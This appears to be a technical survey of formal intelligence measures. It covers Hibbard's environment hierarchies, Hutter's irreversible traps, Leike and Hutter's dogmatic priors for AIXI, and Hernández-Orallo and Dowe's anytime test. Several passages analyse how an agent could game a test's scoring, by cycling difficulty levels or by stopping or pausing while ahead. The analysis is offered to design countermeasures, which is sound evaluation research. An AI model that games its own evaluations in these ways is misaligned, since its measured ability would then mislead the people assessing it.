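Hibbard also ran the game on a computer, with players that used lookup tables to learn each other's behavior. A player's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Across a broad range of settings, one player ended up with all the memory and kept it, unless both made random choices often enough. He took this as evidence that computing resources decide the game at modest scales too. The evidence is limited because his rules turned small leads into large ones by giving the winner more memory.

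### Opponents as a scale

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) sorts evaders into levels by how much computing time they use, and defines an agent's intelligence as the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader. The scale is based on the advantage in computing time that Legg had thought made the problem trivial.

The levels come from a list of time limits, g1, g2, g3 and so on. Each limit is a primitive recursive function, meaning that a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. These functions include n², 2^n and many that grow far faster. Level m contains every evader whose computing time, after some round, stays below the largest of the first m limits. Every level therefore contains all the evaders in lower levels. Where a limit would fall as the game goes on, Hibbard uses its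 highest value so far.

Hibbard suggested starting with small limits so that the scale can measure weak agents. The first hundred limits are the constants 1 to 100, and the next hundred are n, 2n, 3n, up to 100n, where n is the round number. To reach level 103, for instance, an agent has to learn to predict every evader that eventually takes fewer than 3n steps to produce its nth symbol.

Every agent whose own computing time stays within a primitive recursive limit has a finite score. The agent's diagonal environment is an evader that takes only a little longer to run than the agent, so it appears somewhere in the hierarchy, and the agent gets no further than the level below it. A diagonal environment therefore sets an upper bound on an agent's score in Hibbard's measure, whereas it only slightly lowers the agent's score in Υ. Every level can still be passed, because Hibbard's proof gives,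 for each one, an agent that passes it and has a primitive recursive computing time.

Hibbard wanted the hierarchy to be endless because a finite set of environments can't separate agents above some level of intelligence. Two agents that do as well as possible in all of them tie, even if one would do much better in harder environments. He made this objection to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test, but it applies equally to his own 2008 model, which has an upper limit H. The objection is stronger against a definition of intelligence than against a practical test, since any completed test has a finite number of tasks.

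Agents whose computing time outgrows every primitive recursive function would all tie at the top of the 2011 hierarchy, because they could learn to predict the evaders at every level. Hibbard therefore claims only that the measure covers agents with primitive recursive computing time. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) uses the same class as a benchmark for prediction and proves that its "superpredictor" differs in performance from every fixed predictor in the class.

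### A version with finite machines

Hibbard gave a second version of the measure in which both players are finite state machines and level m contains all evaders with up to m states. It is easier to work through by hand. An evader with one state has no memory beyond the predictor's last choice, so there are only four of them:

- always choose 0;
- always choose 1;
- copy the predictor's last choice;
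- do the opposite of the predictor's last choice.

The stay-or-switch agent, starting with 0, learns to predict the first three opponents. Against the evader that does the opposite, it loses every other round forever, so it fails level 1 and scores 0. A predictor that always chooses 0 beats only two of the four but gets the same score, because Hibbard's scoring is all or nothing at each level. A random agent also scores 0, because it wins half its rounds against any opponent but never stops making mistakes. Hibbard suggested that a later version might pass agents that predict some fixed proportion of rounds greater than half.

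An agent's number of states limits its score. An evader can defeat an agent with s states by tracking the agent's current state and its own last symbol, which takes at most 2s states. The agent's score is therefore below 2s, so an agent with ten states can't get past level 19.

An examiner could run this version at low levels. A match between an agent with ten states and an evader with two must start repeating itself within 80 rounds, so its outcome is soon clear. But the number of evaders with a given starting state grows quickly, from 256 with two states to 46,656 with three and about 10^26 with ten. To compare how quickly agents at the same level learn, Hibbard also recorded t, the time step after which an agent predicts every evader at its level correctly.

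### The order of the levels

A score of 150 in the 2011 measure can't be interpreted without the list of time limits. If someone moves 2^n to the top of the list, level 1 requires an agent to predict every evader that eventually stays below 2^n steps. An agent that scored 150 under the old list would then score 0 if it couldn't do this. The distance between two scores is just as arbitrary, since anyone can insert extra limits between them.

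Rearranging the list can't always reverse a ranking. If one agent can handle every time limit that another can, it scores at least as high on any list. A reversal is possible when each agent can handle a time limit that the other can't, because the order of those two limits on the list then determines which agent is rated more intelligent. This can happen because two time limits can keep overtaking each other forever, so that neither is stricter in the long run.

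Samuel Alexander and Hibbard revised the measure in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021). They kept the idea of measuring an agent by how fast the running times of its defeated opponents grow, but called Hibbard's way of measuring that growth somewhat arbitrary and surveyed alternatives. One is big-O notation, which ignores constant factors, so that 3n and 100n count as the same rate. This removes some of the dependence on the list, and also on the computer, because a machine that runs every program twice as fast no longer changes the result. It also loses some fine distinctions, since Hibbard's list has a hundred levels between n and 100n that big-O notation merges into one. Some pairs of growth rates have no order in this notation, so the resulting classification of agents doesn't always determine which of two is more intelligent.

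The revision still ranks opponents by computing time. An evader that runs quickly but follows a long, intricate rule belongs to a low level, even though an agent may need a very long time to identify the rule. Hibbard suggested a variant that ranks evaders by Levin complexity, which is the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. This would place intricate rules higher, but the ranking would again depend on a reference machine because it would include program length.

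## Traps that cannot be undone, and reference machines that favour them

In Hibbard's hierarchy, an agent can make early mistakes and still pass if it eventually stops making them. In other environments, a mistake at the first step can never be undone. Hutter described a pair of these in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent chooses between two actions at the first step. In one environment, the first action leads to full reward at every later step and the second leads to none. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. Nothing the agent does after the first step changes its reward. Hutter called the good outcome heaven and the bad one hell.

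The agent chooses before it has seen anything, so it must behave the same way in both environments. If it goes left, it gets all the reward in the first and none in the second. If it tosses a coin, it can expect half the reward in each. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) states the limit in terms of regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best policy. If the two environments are equally likely, no algorithm can have an expected regret below T/2 over T steps, even if it knows everything about the problem except which door is which.

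A diagonal environment needs some information about the agent it is designed to defeat, such as the agent's code or a table of its actions. These two environments contain no such information, and both have very short programs. But one of them also defeats AIXI if AIXI can only choose left or right.

A hard problem differs from a trap because an agent can still solve it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes environments in which only one of N outputs earns a reward. An agent has to try the outputs one at a time, so in the worst case it makes N − 1 mistakes before it can repeat the right answer forever. A longer test increases the loss in the hall, but here it reduces the share of the reward lost to early mistakes. With 1,000 outputs, the agent gets at least 99.9 per cent of the reward over a million steps.

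Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing in a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best attainable average in every one of them. No policy is self-optimizing in a class that contains both halls. Hutter concluded that nobody can blame AIXI for failing at tasks no policy can solve. He also suggested counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards, which he thought fairer. Choosing the wrong door then counts as a single mistake, made without the information needed to avoid it.

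*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that some criteria count an agent in hell as successful, because all its remaining actions are equally good, so whatever it does is optimal. By the same reasoning, a crashed robotic vehicle would count as successful.

The effect on Υ depends on the weights. Suppose heaven gives a total reward of 1. Then an agent that goes left with probability p earns p times the weight of the first environment plus 1 − p times the weight of the second. If the weights are equal, as they are on a machine that treats every environment and its reward-reversed copy alike, all agents earn the same total from the pair and no ranking changes. If one environment's program is one bit shorter, that environment has twice the weight, and agents that happen to prefer its good door gain an advantage unrelated to skill.

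### Environments an agent can recover from

A tester could exclude the pair by admitting only environments in which an agent can recover from its mistakes. The usual condition is ergodicity, which applies to Markov decision processes, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* calls such a process ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other under every policy. The process is communicating if, for any two states, at least one policy leads from the first to the second.

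The hall is neither communicating nor ergodic, since no action leads out of either room. Suppose instead that each room leads back to the hall after ten steps. The environment is now communicating, and an agent can try both doors, lose about ten rewards and choose correctly from then on. It still isn't ergodic, because an agent that always goes left never sees the other room. It would be ergodic if each door also had some chance of leading to the other door's room.

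In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved that this kind of restriction helps. If a class of environments has a self-optimizing policy, then the agent that maximises expected reward under a weighted mixture of the class is also self-optimizing. Ergodic Markov decision processes form such a class. Prediction problems do too, because the agent's guesses don't affect the sequence, so a wrong guess can't prevent later rewards.

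But requiring ergodicity excludes much more than the unfair pair. Suppose a sign in the hall shows which door is which. It is reasonable to test whether an agent reads the sign, but the rooms are still irreversible, so an ergodic class excludes the hall with or without the sign. It also excludes any other task with a permanent mistake that a careful agent could have foreseen.

The restriction also changes which agents score well. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that agents designed to reduce their average regret to zero in ergodic processes fall into traps wherever traps exist. It makes the same point about asymptotically optimal agents, which must keep trying everything to guarantee that they eventually act optimally. A test without traps would reward this exploration without ever penalising it.

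There are ways to deal with traps without assuming ergodicity. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* considers agents that can ask for help. In the hall example, an agent would need to ask only one question. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test replaces ergodicity with reward-sensitivity, a condition on the rewards an agent can still influence.

### The dogmatic prior

The choice of reference machine does limited damage to prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine changes this bound only by a constant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the average-case guarantee for trained predictors that only approximate this method also keeps its form on another machine. The constants can be large, though. If complexities on the two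 machines differ by up to c bits, the bound can multiply the predictor's approximation error by about 4^c, which is roughly a million for ten bits.

Leike and Hutter showed that no such guarantee exists for AIXI. A predictor with a wrong belief about the next bit still sees that bit, but an agent that wrongly believes the right-hand door leads to hell never opens it, and so never learns that it was wrong.

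Their proof starts with any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ, a weighted average of all the environments in the class that gives each of them some weight. They build an environment ν that produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ would for as long as the agent acts as π would. At the first departure from π, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. They then give AIXI a new mixture,

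ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment still has some weight, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture. On a reference machine that produces it, ν has a very short program, and programs written for the old machine need about log₂(1/ε) extra bits. For ε = 0.01 that is seven bits.

While AIXI follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so its observations cannot change the probabilities it assigns to them, which stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. With ε = 0.01, AIXI remains about 99 per cent certain that it is in ν. If the best possible future has value 1, departing from π has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, just under 0.01. Following π has exactly the same value as it had under the old mixture. If that value is more than 0.01, AIXI follows π.

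For every computable policy π, every universal mixture ξ and every ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ that makes π's action the only optimal one after any history in which the agent has always acted as π would and π's expected value under ξ is still above ε. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and percepts, and a discount that keeps the total reward finite. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because AIXI with this prior follows π as if it were an ideology, and can abandon it only once π's expected value under ξ has fallen to ε or below.

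The proof treats the mixture ξ as one of the environments, so the class must include environments that a program can only approximate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's thesis, adapts the proof to classes that don't contain the mixture. It pairs each environment with another that behaves identically while the agent follows π but leads to hell if the agent deviates, and it gives the second far more weight than the first.

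A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform badly on very easy tasks. Suppose a policy π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π is right a third of the time, less often than an agent that guesses by tossing a coin. Given several slot machines, AIXI with a dogmatic prior may play a poor one forever, provided it pays something.

Leike and Hutter mention an exception to this result. In the class of all ergodic Markov decision processes, an agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture eventually plays optimally, provided that it looks further and further ahead. The dogmatic prior works by making AIXI expect a permanent loss, like the one in the two-door example, and no environment in an ergodic class contains such a loss.

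Even without hell, an agent can stop exploring too soon. In an example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one button always gives a reward of 1/2. A second button gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to this step never coming, and it values a reward a tenth less for each step of delay. If it tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, it raises the probability that the button will never give a reward to 102/103. Another attempt would gain the agent 5 in total if it succeeded, but the chance of success is at most 1/103, so the expected gain is at most about 0.05. A failed attempt loses 0.5. The agent therefore never tries again, even if the button starts giving rewards at step 101.

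*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, and says that more exploration reduces the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts on it for a while. Leike and Hutter also discuss an exploring agent called BayesExp, which eventually plays optimally on average whatever the reference machine. But this exploration exposes the agent to traps, because BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the same standard of optimality by walking into a trap where the best remaining policy is simple.

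### How far the scores can move

Discounting makes distant rewards count for little, so an agent that copies a policy π for long enough has nearly the same value as π in every environment. For any computable policy, there is therefore a reference machine under which AIXI scores almost the same as that policy.

The policy can be terrible. An agent that minimises expected reward as well as AIXI maximises it has the lowest possible Υ. A program that stores this agent's first k actions in a table can score arbitrarily close to that minimum. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that program then scores almost as badly on the original machine, although it is optimal under its own prior.

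An examiner can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose the test's environment weights to make it fail. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. The examiner gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which left leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores less than 0.001, and an agent that starts by going right scores more than 0.999. No deterministic agent scores in between, because the first action determines almost the entire score. Hibbard's earlier construction used a table of AIXI's first n actions, while this one needs only the first.

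Conversely, for any ε > 0, any computable policy scores within ε of the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter's example is a policy of doing nothing. The maximum is always below 1, because an environment that never gives any reward has some weight on every machine.

Leike and Hutter also found machines on which all agents tie if only the first m steps count. With two actions, 0 and 1, every program on such a machine begins with m bits, one for each step. Where the bit is 1, the environment receives the opposite of the action the agent chose. All m-bit strings have equal weight, so the environment in effect receives random actions whatever the agent does. Every agent therefore gets the same score, as in Hibbard's average over equally weighted environments. The result fails if the test runs longer than m steps on the same machine.

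These are all existence proofs, and none shows that an ordinary programming language would produce such scores. Legg and Hutter reported that natural choices of machine did not much affect the order of some simple agents. The proofs do rule out a guarantee that covers every machine, so anyone defending Υ has to specify which machines they mean.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that seems to avoid the reference machine altogether, because it compares policies without weighting the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, as is any agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of any class of environments.

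Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality doesn't rule out any policy. Suppose another policy does better than a policy π in some environment. The two policies must choose different actions after some history that both could have produced. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that replays the observations and rewards of this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is π's and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π in this environment, so it can't be at least as good as π in every environment.

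For two agents that differ in their first action, the buddy environment is one of Hutter's halls. It is the reverse of a diagonal environment because it rewards the agent for acting as it does. It also requires much less information about the agent. It stores only one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if π is not, and a finite-state process can produce it.

Even if traps were excluded, the standard would still fail when a score is the total discounted reward. The environment could withhold one reward from the challenger when the two agents first disagree, then reward both equally, and the challenger would still have the lower total.

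The theorem also limits what anyone can say about Υ without specifying a reference machine. If two agents' values differ in at least one computable environment, the theorem implies that each does better than the other in some environment. A tester can therefore put either agent ahead by using Hibbard's method of building a machine around one chosen environment.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that theorems in algorithmic information theory hold for every universal machine. It applies the same rule to a physical theory built on that mathematics, so a statement counts as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. By this rule, Υ does not determine which of the two agents is more intelligent. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* cites the dependence on the machine as a reason to look for a different definition.

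### Experience before the test

Legg and Veness reply that a very powerful agent such as AIXI will score high on any reference machine if it can train on sample environments before the test, as Legg and Hutter had suggested. Training works fairly well against the rigged test, since AIXI should learn to go right after a few sample rounds in which left led to hell. But the examiner has to take the agent out of hell between rounds, so the trap can be undone during training.

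Training is less helpful to an AIXI with a dogmatic prior. If it chooses its own actions during training, it still follows π and sees nothing that contradicts the prior. A trainer would have to force it to depart from π. AIXI would then discard ν after a single positive reward, because ν never gives one after a departure. But someone who knew how long the training would last could write a version of ν that punishes departures only after training ends.

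*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) formalizes prior experience for prediction by spreading weight over all universal machines and updating those weights on a dataset of earlier sequences. The total excess error on the dataset stays below a bound set by the complexity of the process that generated it, so the average excess error falls to zero as the dataset grows. Choosing the initial weights still amounts to choosing a machine, because Young also proves that the priors obtained by mixing over machines are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors. A large dataset makes that choice matter less. The result doesn't carry over to AIXI, because a predictor's dataset contains what came next, whereas an agent's history leaves out what its other actions would have led to.

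### The search for a natural machine

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the dogmatic machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say why in a way that excludes them and leaves something useful. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's own complexity, measured by how many internal states and symbols it has. They also cited work by Markus Müller, who hoped to identify the simplest universal machines without choosing one of them as the standard for simplicity. Müller considered how likely one machine is to simulate another, given the length of the program it needs to do so, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process leaves unchanged. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no such distribution exists.

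They also consider accepting a machine only if it and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but object that this moves the choice to the standard machine. Their figures suggest that the rule would exclude dogmas about complicated policies more readily than dogmas about simple ones. When ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to simulate the original. The original can simulate the dogmatic machine with a program whose length is roughly the complexity of the policy π, plus that of ε and a constant. A policy such as "always press the first button" adds very little to that length. The rule works better against the machine on which all agents tie. For a test of m steps, that machine needs m extra bits to simulate the original.

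*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a convention instead. Researchers would agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people converge on because it stands out. They would put their own knowledge and preferred languages in an oracle, a separate data source the machine can consult. If the agreed machine also keeps the programs used in the proofs short, the constants in results about induction stay small and the exact choice of machine matters little. The convention doesn't by itself protect an agent, because a dogma could be moved between the oracle and the machine. The paper notes that any finite body of knowledge in the oracle could be built into the machine instead.

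### Dependence as a feature

If knowledge and reference machine are interchangeable, it may be reasonable for the measure to depend on the machine. Sterkenburg argues that a prior expresses assumptions about the world, that nobody can justify such assumptions absolutely, and that in this sense no prior is universal. On this view, Leike and Hutter's theorem describes an agent with bad assumptions, which unsurprisingly does badly.

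*From AGI to ASI* is more confident, calling AIXI's prior "not an arbitrary choice" and arguing that it follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory. Both positions can be partly right, because the theory gives a reason for weights that fall with program length but doesn't determine which language the programs are written in. Dogmatic machines are possible because that choice is left open.

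Legg and Veness describe how a tester might choose the reference machine well. A very simple machine favours small abstract puzzles like those in some IQ tests. A complex machine could contain three-dimensional space and elementary physics, or resemble the real world so closely that each challenge would be as probable in the test as it is in life. They thought this was the best use of a complex machine. For their own first tests, they chose a very simple one because realistic machines are far harder to develop.

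In a particular world, an agent that knows that world can easily outperform a more general one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would know less about Earth than Google's driving system, although AIXI would do better at tasks unrelated to driving. A reference machine modelled on the real world would favour agents with such knowledge. It would presumably give little weight to environments that end all reward after one unorthodox action, but still include dangers such as cliffs and poisons. However, the tester would have to decide which features of the world to include, whereas Legg and Hutter claimed that universal intelligence depends on no subjective criteria.

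## The anytime intelligence test and its two conditions on environments

Choosing a different reference machine changes how much each environment counts. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also changed which environments a tester may use. They wanted a test that would work for a person, an ape or a program of any speed and level of ability. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. Since testing time is short, they didn't want to spend it on environments that reveal nothing about the agent.

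They therefore require every environment to be reward-sensitive, meaning that the agent can always still affect its rewards, and balanced, meaning that the expected total reward of an agent acting at random is zero. These two conditions exclude the two-door trap and the indifferent, benevolent and hostile environments described earlier, but not environments written to defeat a particular agent.

### Environments that tell agents apart

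Psychometricians, who design mental tests, judge a question partly by its discriminating power, which is how well it separates stronger examinees from weaker ones. A question has none if everyone gets it right or everyone gets it wrong. Item response theory, a family of statistical models behind many modern tests, estimates each question's difficulty and discriminating power. In *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo adapted both measures to AI benchmarks, including a set of Atari 2600 games.

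These estimates come from the answers of earlier examinees, so they depend on who those examinees were. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to set task difficulty from theory instead, and they looked for a rule that would tell a tester whether an environment is useful from the environment itself. Their examples of useless environments are ones that stop responding, always give the same reward, or produce observations and rewards at random. Almost any two agents would score the same in these. Insa Cabrera (2010), in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes*, faced the same problem when writing software to generate random environments, because not all of them are useful for measurement.

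Hernández-Orallo and Dowe do not require environments to be ergodic, which they take to mean that an agent can always recover from a bad decision. They reject this requirement because many real environments give no second chance. They add that agents with endless second chances tend to act greedily and reflect less, and that ergodic environments seem easier to learn.

Their own condition is weaker and concerns only rewards. A deterministic environment is n-actions reward-sensitive if, after every finite sequence of actions, there are two continuations of the same length, at most n actions, that give different total rewards. In an environment that involves chance, the expected totals must differ.

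Not every action has to affect the agent's rewards. An agent may go through the wrong door and never get back, as long as its behaviour on the other side still affects its rewards. The original two-door trap fails because nothing the agent does after the first step changes its rewards. An environment that gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 forever after also fails, although it satisfies Legg and Hutter's cap on the total reward.

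The choice of n determines how long an agent's actions can go without consequences. If n is 10,000, an environment can give no reward for thousands of actions before it starts to respond, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recommend a small n. It also shouldn't exceed the number of actions in the test, or the consequences might appear only after the test has ended.

A footnote suggests a stricter version with a minimum size for the difference. It gives the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards as a good choice, provided n is much larger than 1. With rewards from −1 to 1, the two continuations would then have to differ by at least 2.

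They argue that English draughts (checkers) isn't reward-sensitive, because in some positions a player facing a perfect opponent is certain to lose and can only affect how. Changing the scoring so that losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25 fixes this, since a player in a hopeless position then has a reason to choose one move over another.

Taken literally, the definition is more lenient than this, because it compares totals after equal numbers of actions. If a loss subtracts a point, then after 25 moves only one line of play has lost the point, so the totals differ for the next 20 moves even under the old scoring, and permanently under the new scoring.

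### An expected total of zero for random play

Environments need to be balanced partly because agents can act at different speeds. *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2009) gives the example of students who have half an hour to do as many exercises as they can. One gets 18 out of 42 right. Another guesses at 5,000 and gets 50 right, so the guesser has the higher total. If rewards are never negative, a random agent can usually raise its total by acting faster or for longer.

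Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore let rewards be negative. An environment is balanced if every reward is between −1 and 1 and the random agent's rewards satisfy

E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + ...) = 0,

where E is the expected value. A negative reward needn't be a punishment. An examiner testing an ape could give it no fruit for a reward below −1/3, one piece for a reward between −1/3 and 1/3, and two pieces for anything higher.

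The worked example has three cells, each with its own button. One cell contains a white ball, one contains a black ball and one is empty. The agent sees the cells and presses a button. The white ball's button gives a reward of 1 (two bananas), the empty cell's gives 0 (one banana) and the black ball's gives −1 (no banana). In each round, the environment picks one of four arrangements with equal probability.

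| Cells shown | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| White, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| White, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

A robot that always presses button 1 averages 1/2, and one that always presses button 2 or button 3 averages −1/4. Each row adds up to 0, so a robot that presses at random averages 0 and the environment is balanced. An agent that looks for the white ball gets 1 every time.

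A random agent's expected total reward only has to reach 0 in the limit, as *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) also notes when restating the definition. An environment could therefore give 1 for the first action and −1 for the second, whatever the agent does, and be fair from then on. An examiner who stopped the test after one action would record a total of 1 for a random agent. An anytime test therefore needs the stricter version in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, which requires an expected total of 0 whenever the test stops, for random agents of any constant speed.

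A tester can prove that an environment is balanced, check this by experiment, or use a class in which every environment meets both conditions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention Λ, a large class designed for this purpose, and suggest that testers could otherwise filter environments with a program.

They also describe some small classes of environments. In one, each button changes the colour of a cup, and the environment also changes one cup at each step. The reward is 1 if all the cups are white, −1 if they are all black and 0 otherwise. Random play is equally likely to produce either colour, so its expected reward is 0.

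Another class consists of finite state machines whose states form a fully connected graph. If that means an agent can get from any state to any other, this class excludes irreversible mistakes. It meets the reward condition by imposing the restriction that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had rejected.

### How the test adapts to the agent

The test starts with very easy environments and very short time limits, then adjusts to the agent:

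1. Set the complexity level ξ to 1 and the time limit τ to one microsecond.
2. Pick an unused environment that meets both conditions and has a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and try again.
3. Let the agent act in this environment until the time limit, and record its average reward R.
4. Multiply ξ by 1 + R/2 and τ by 3/2, then return to step 2.

When the examiner stops the test, the agent's score is the mean of its recorded averages. Because K isn't computable, the test uses Ktmax, which adds the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of the longest time the program takes to respond to an action. Ktmax is computable because it covers only a fixed number of interactions. It also favours environments that respond quickly, so that examinees don't have to wait.

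The level rises by half after an average reward of 1 and falls by half after an average of −1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made the change proportional to the reward to prevent a form of cheating. If any failure lowered the level by a full step, an agent could score 1 in an easy environment, score −0.01 in the next one to get back to the easy level, and repeat. It would average about 0.5 without succeeding in a hard environment. Under their rule, an agent that rises from level 10 to level 15 needs an average of −2/3 to get back to 10, so each cycle averages only 1/6. The agent also can't play the same environment twice.

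The short time limits at the start are harder on slow agents. Since the limit grows by half each time, it first exceeds one second in the 36th environment and two minutes in the 47th. A person who needs a second for each action would score 0 in the first 35 environments because they would have no time to act. If the test ended after the 47th environment, a little over six minutes in, their average would be only about 0.26 even with perfect scores in the other 12.

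Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that slow agents will get many zeros at first, and they let an examiner who knows something about the agent start with a longer time limit. They also define a version that counts actions instead of seconds, which removes the penalty for slowness but makes the test very long for slow agents. They suggest giving an unknown agent both versions. A low score on the timed version and a high score on the other would indicate that the agent is slow but intelligent.

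### Stopping while ahead

Averaging the rewards creates a loophole. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1, and a random agent is equally likely to get either. The agent acts at random until its running total is positive, then stops. Half the time, the first reward is 1 and the agent stops with an average of 1. Otherwise it continues until it has one more win than losses. If this takes 2k + 1 actions, its average is 1/(2k + 1), so the expected average is

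1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/3 + 2/32 × 1/5 + 5/128 × 1/7 + ... = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.57,

where π is the number 3.14159..., not an agent. Each term multiplies the probability of stopping at that point by the average reward there. The numerators 1, 1, 2, 5 and so on are the Catalan numbers, which count the sequences of wins and losses that first go ahead at each point. Hernández-Orallo's own figure is 0.58, which he calculates from a share of winning actions of 0.79.

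The agent's expected total is still 0 if the test has a fixed maximum length. Suppose the test ends after at most three actions. Half the time, the agent stops after the first action, with a total and an average of 1. The other four outcomes each have a probability of 1/8, with totals of 1, −1, −1 and −3 and averages of 1/3, −1/3, −1/3 and −1. The expected total is therefore 0, but the expected average is 1/3, because dividing by the number of actions gives full weight to a quick win and spreads later losses over a longer run.

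Mathematicians call the underlying problem the Chow-Robbins game. A player tosses a fair coin repeatedly, stops at any point and receives the proportion of heads so far. Breiman seems to have posed it first, in 1964, in connection with testing for extrasensory perception, according to Elton's *Exact Solution to the Chow-Robbins Game for almost all n* (2022). An experimenter who stops whenever the subject is ahead can get results that look like evidence of telepathy by chance alone.

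Chow and Robbins proved in 1965 that the best strategy is to stop when the lead of heads over tails reaches a threshold that depends on the number of tosses. *On the Sn/n-Problem* (2019) reports that, in the long run, this threshold grows in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. An agent could therefore do slightly better than 0.57 by waiting for a larger lead after a bad start.

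To remove the gain from stopping, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count fewer rewards the longer an agent has been idle. If the agent has taken n actions, the last of them at time t, and the test ends at time τ, the score is the average of only the first

n* = ⌊n × t/τ⌋

rewards, where the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that takes 12 actions in the first minute and then does nothing has a score based on its first four rewards after three minutes. After more than 12 minutes, no rewards count and the score is 0.

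This defeats the agent that stops while ahead. The agent stopped the first time its total was positive, so its total was zero or negative at every earlier point. Once any time passes after its last action, the average leaves out at least the last reward and covers only one of those earlier stretches, so it can't be positive. Hernández-Orallo states a more general theorem: in a balanced environment, no random agent that eventually stops can keep a positive score in the limit. A competent agent that stops for good also ends up with 0, so it has to keep acting to preserve its score.

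Pausing can still help. Suppose an agent gets rewards of 1, 1 and −1 after one, two and three seconds. If the test ends right after the third reward, the average is 1/3. If the agent pauses and the test ends at four seconds, only the first two rewards count and the average is 1. If the agent keeps pausing, the average stays at 1 until nine seconds have passed, after which no rewards count.

Hernández-Orallo concludes that a test can minimise such timing tricks but not eliminate them. He also states that no timing policy is optimal in every balanced environment. A tester therefore has to treat timing as part of the agent's behaviour, and good timing may distinguish good agents from bad ones.

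### Which environments pass

The table shows which of the awkward environments from earlier sections the two conditions exclude when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The calculations are not Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's.

| Environment | Balanced | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives 0 | Yes | No |
| Always gives 1 | No | No |
| Nine buttons give 1, the tenth gives −1 | No | Yes |
| Nine buttons give −1, the tenth gives 1 | No | Yes |
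| One door leads to 1 forever, the other to −1 forever | Yes | No |
| The same doors, with small differences in reward behind each | Yes | Yes |
| Diagonal environment with two actions | Yes | Yes |

The random agent averages 0.8 in one ten-button game and −0.8 in the other, instead of 0, so neither is balanced. The two-door trap is balanced because a random agent is equally likely to choose either door, but no later action affects the reward.

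Suppose the diagonal environment of a deterministic agent runs a copy of that agent and gives −1 when the player's action matches the copy's and 1 when it differs. With two actions, a random player matches the copy half the time, so its expected reward is 0 at every step, which satisfies even the stricter version of balance. After any history, one action gives 1 and the other gives −1, so the environment is reward-sensitive with n = 1, and the difference of 2 meets the stricter threshold. But when the copied agent is the player, it gets −1 at every step, the lowest possible score.

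The result also holds for more than two actions. With three, the environment can give −1 for a match and 1/2 for either of the other actions. If the agent randomises between two actions, the environment can give 1 for the less likely action and −1 for the other.

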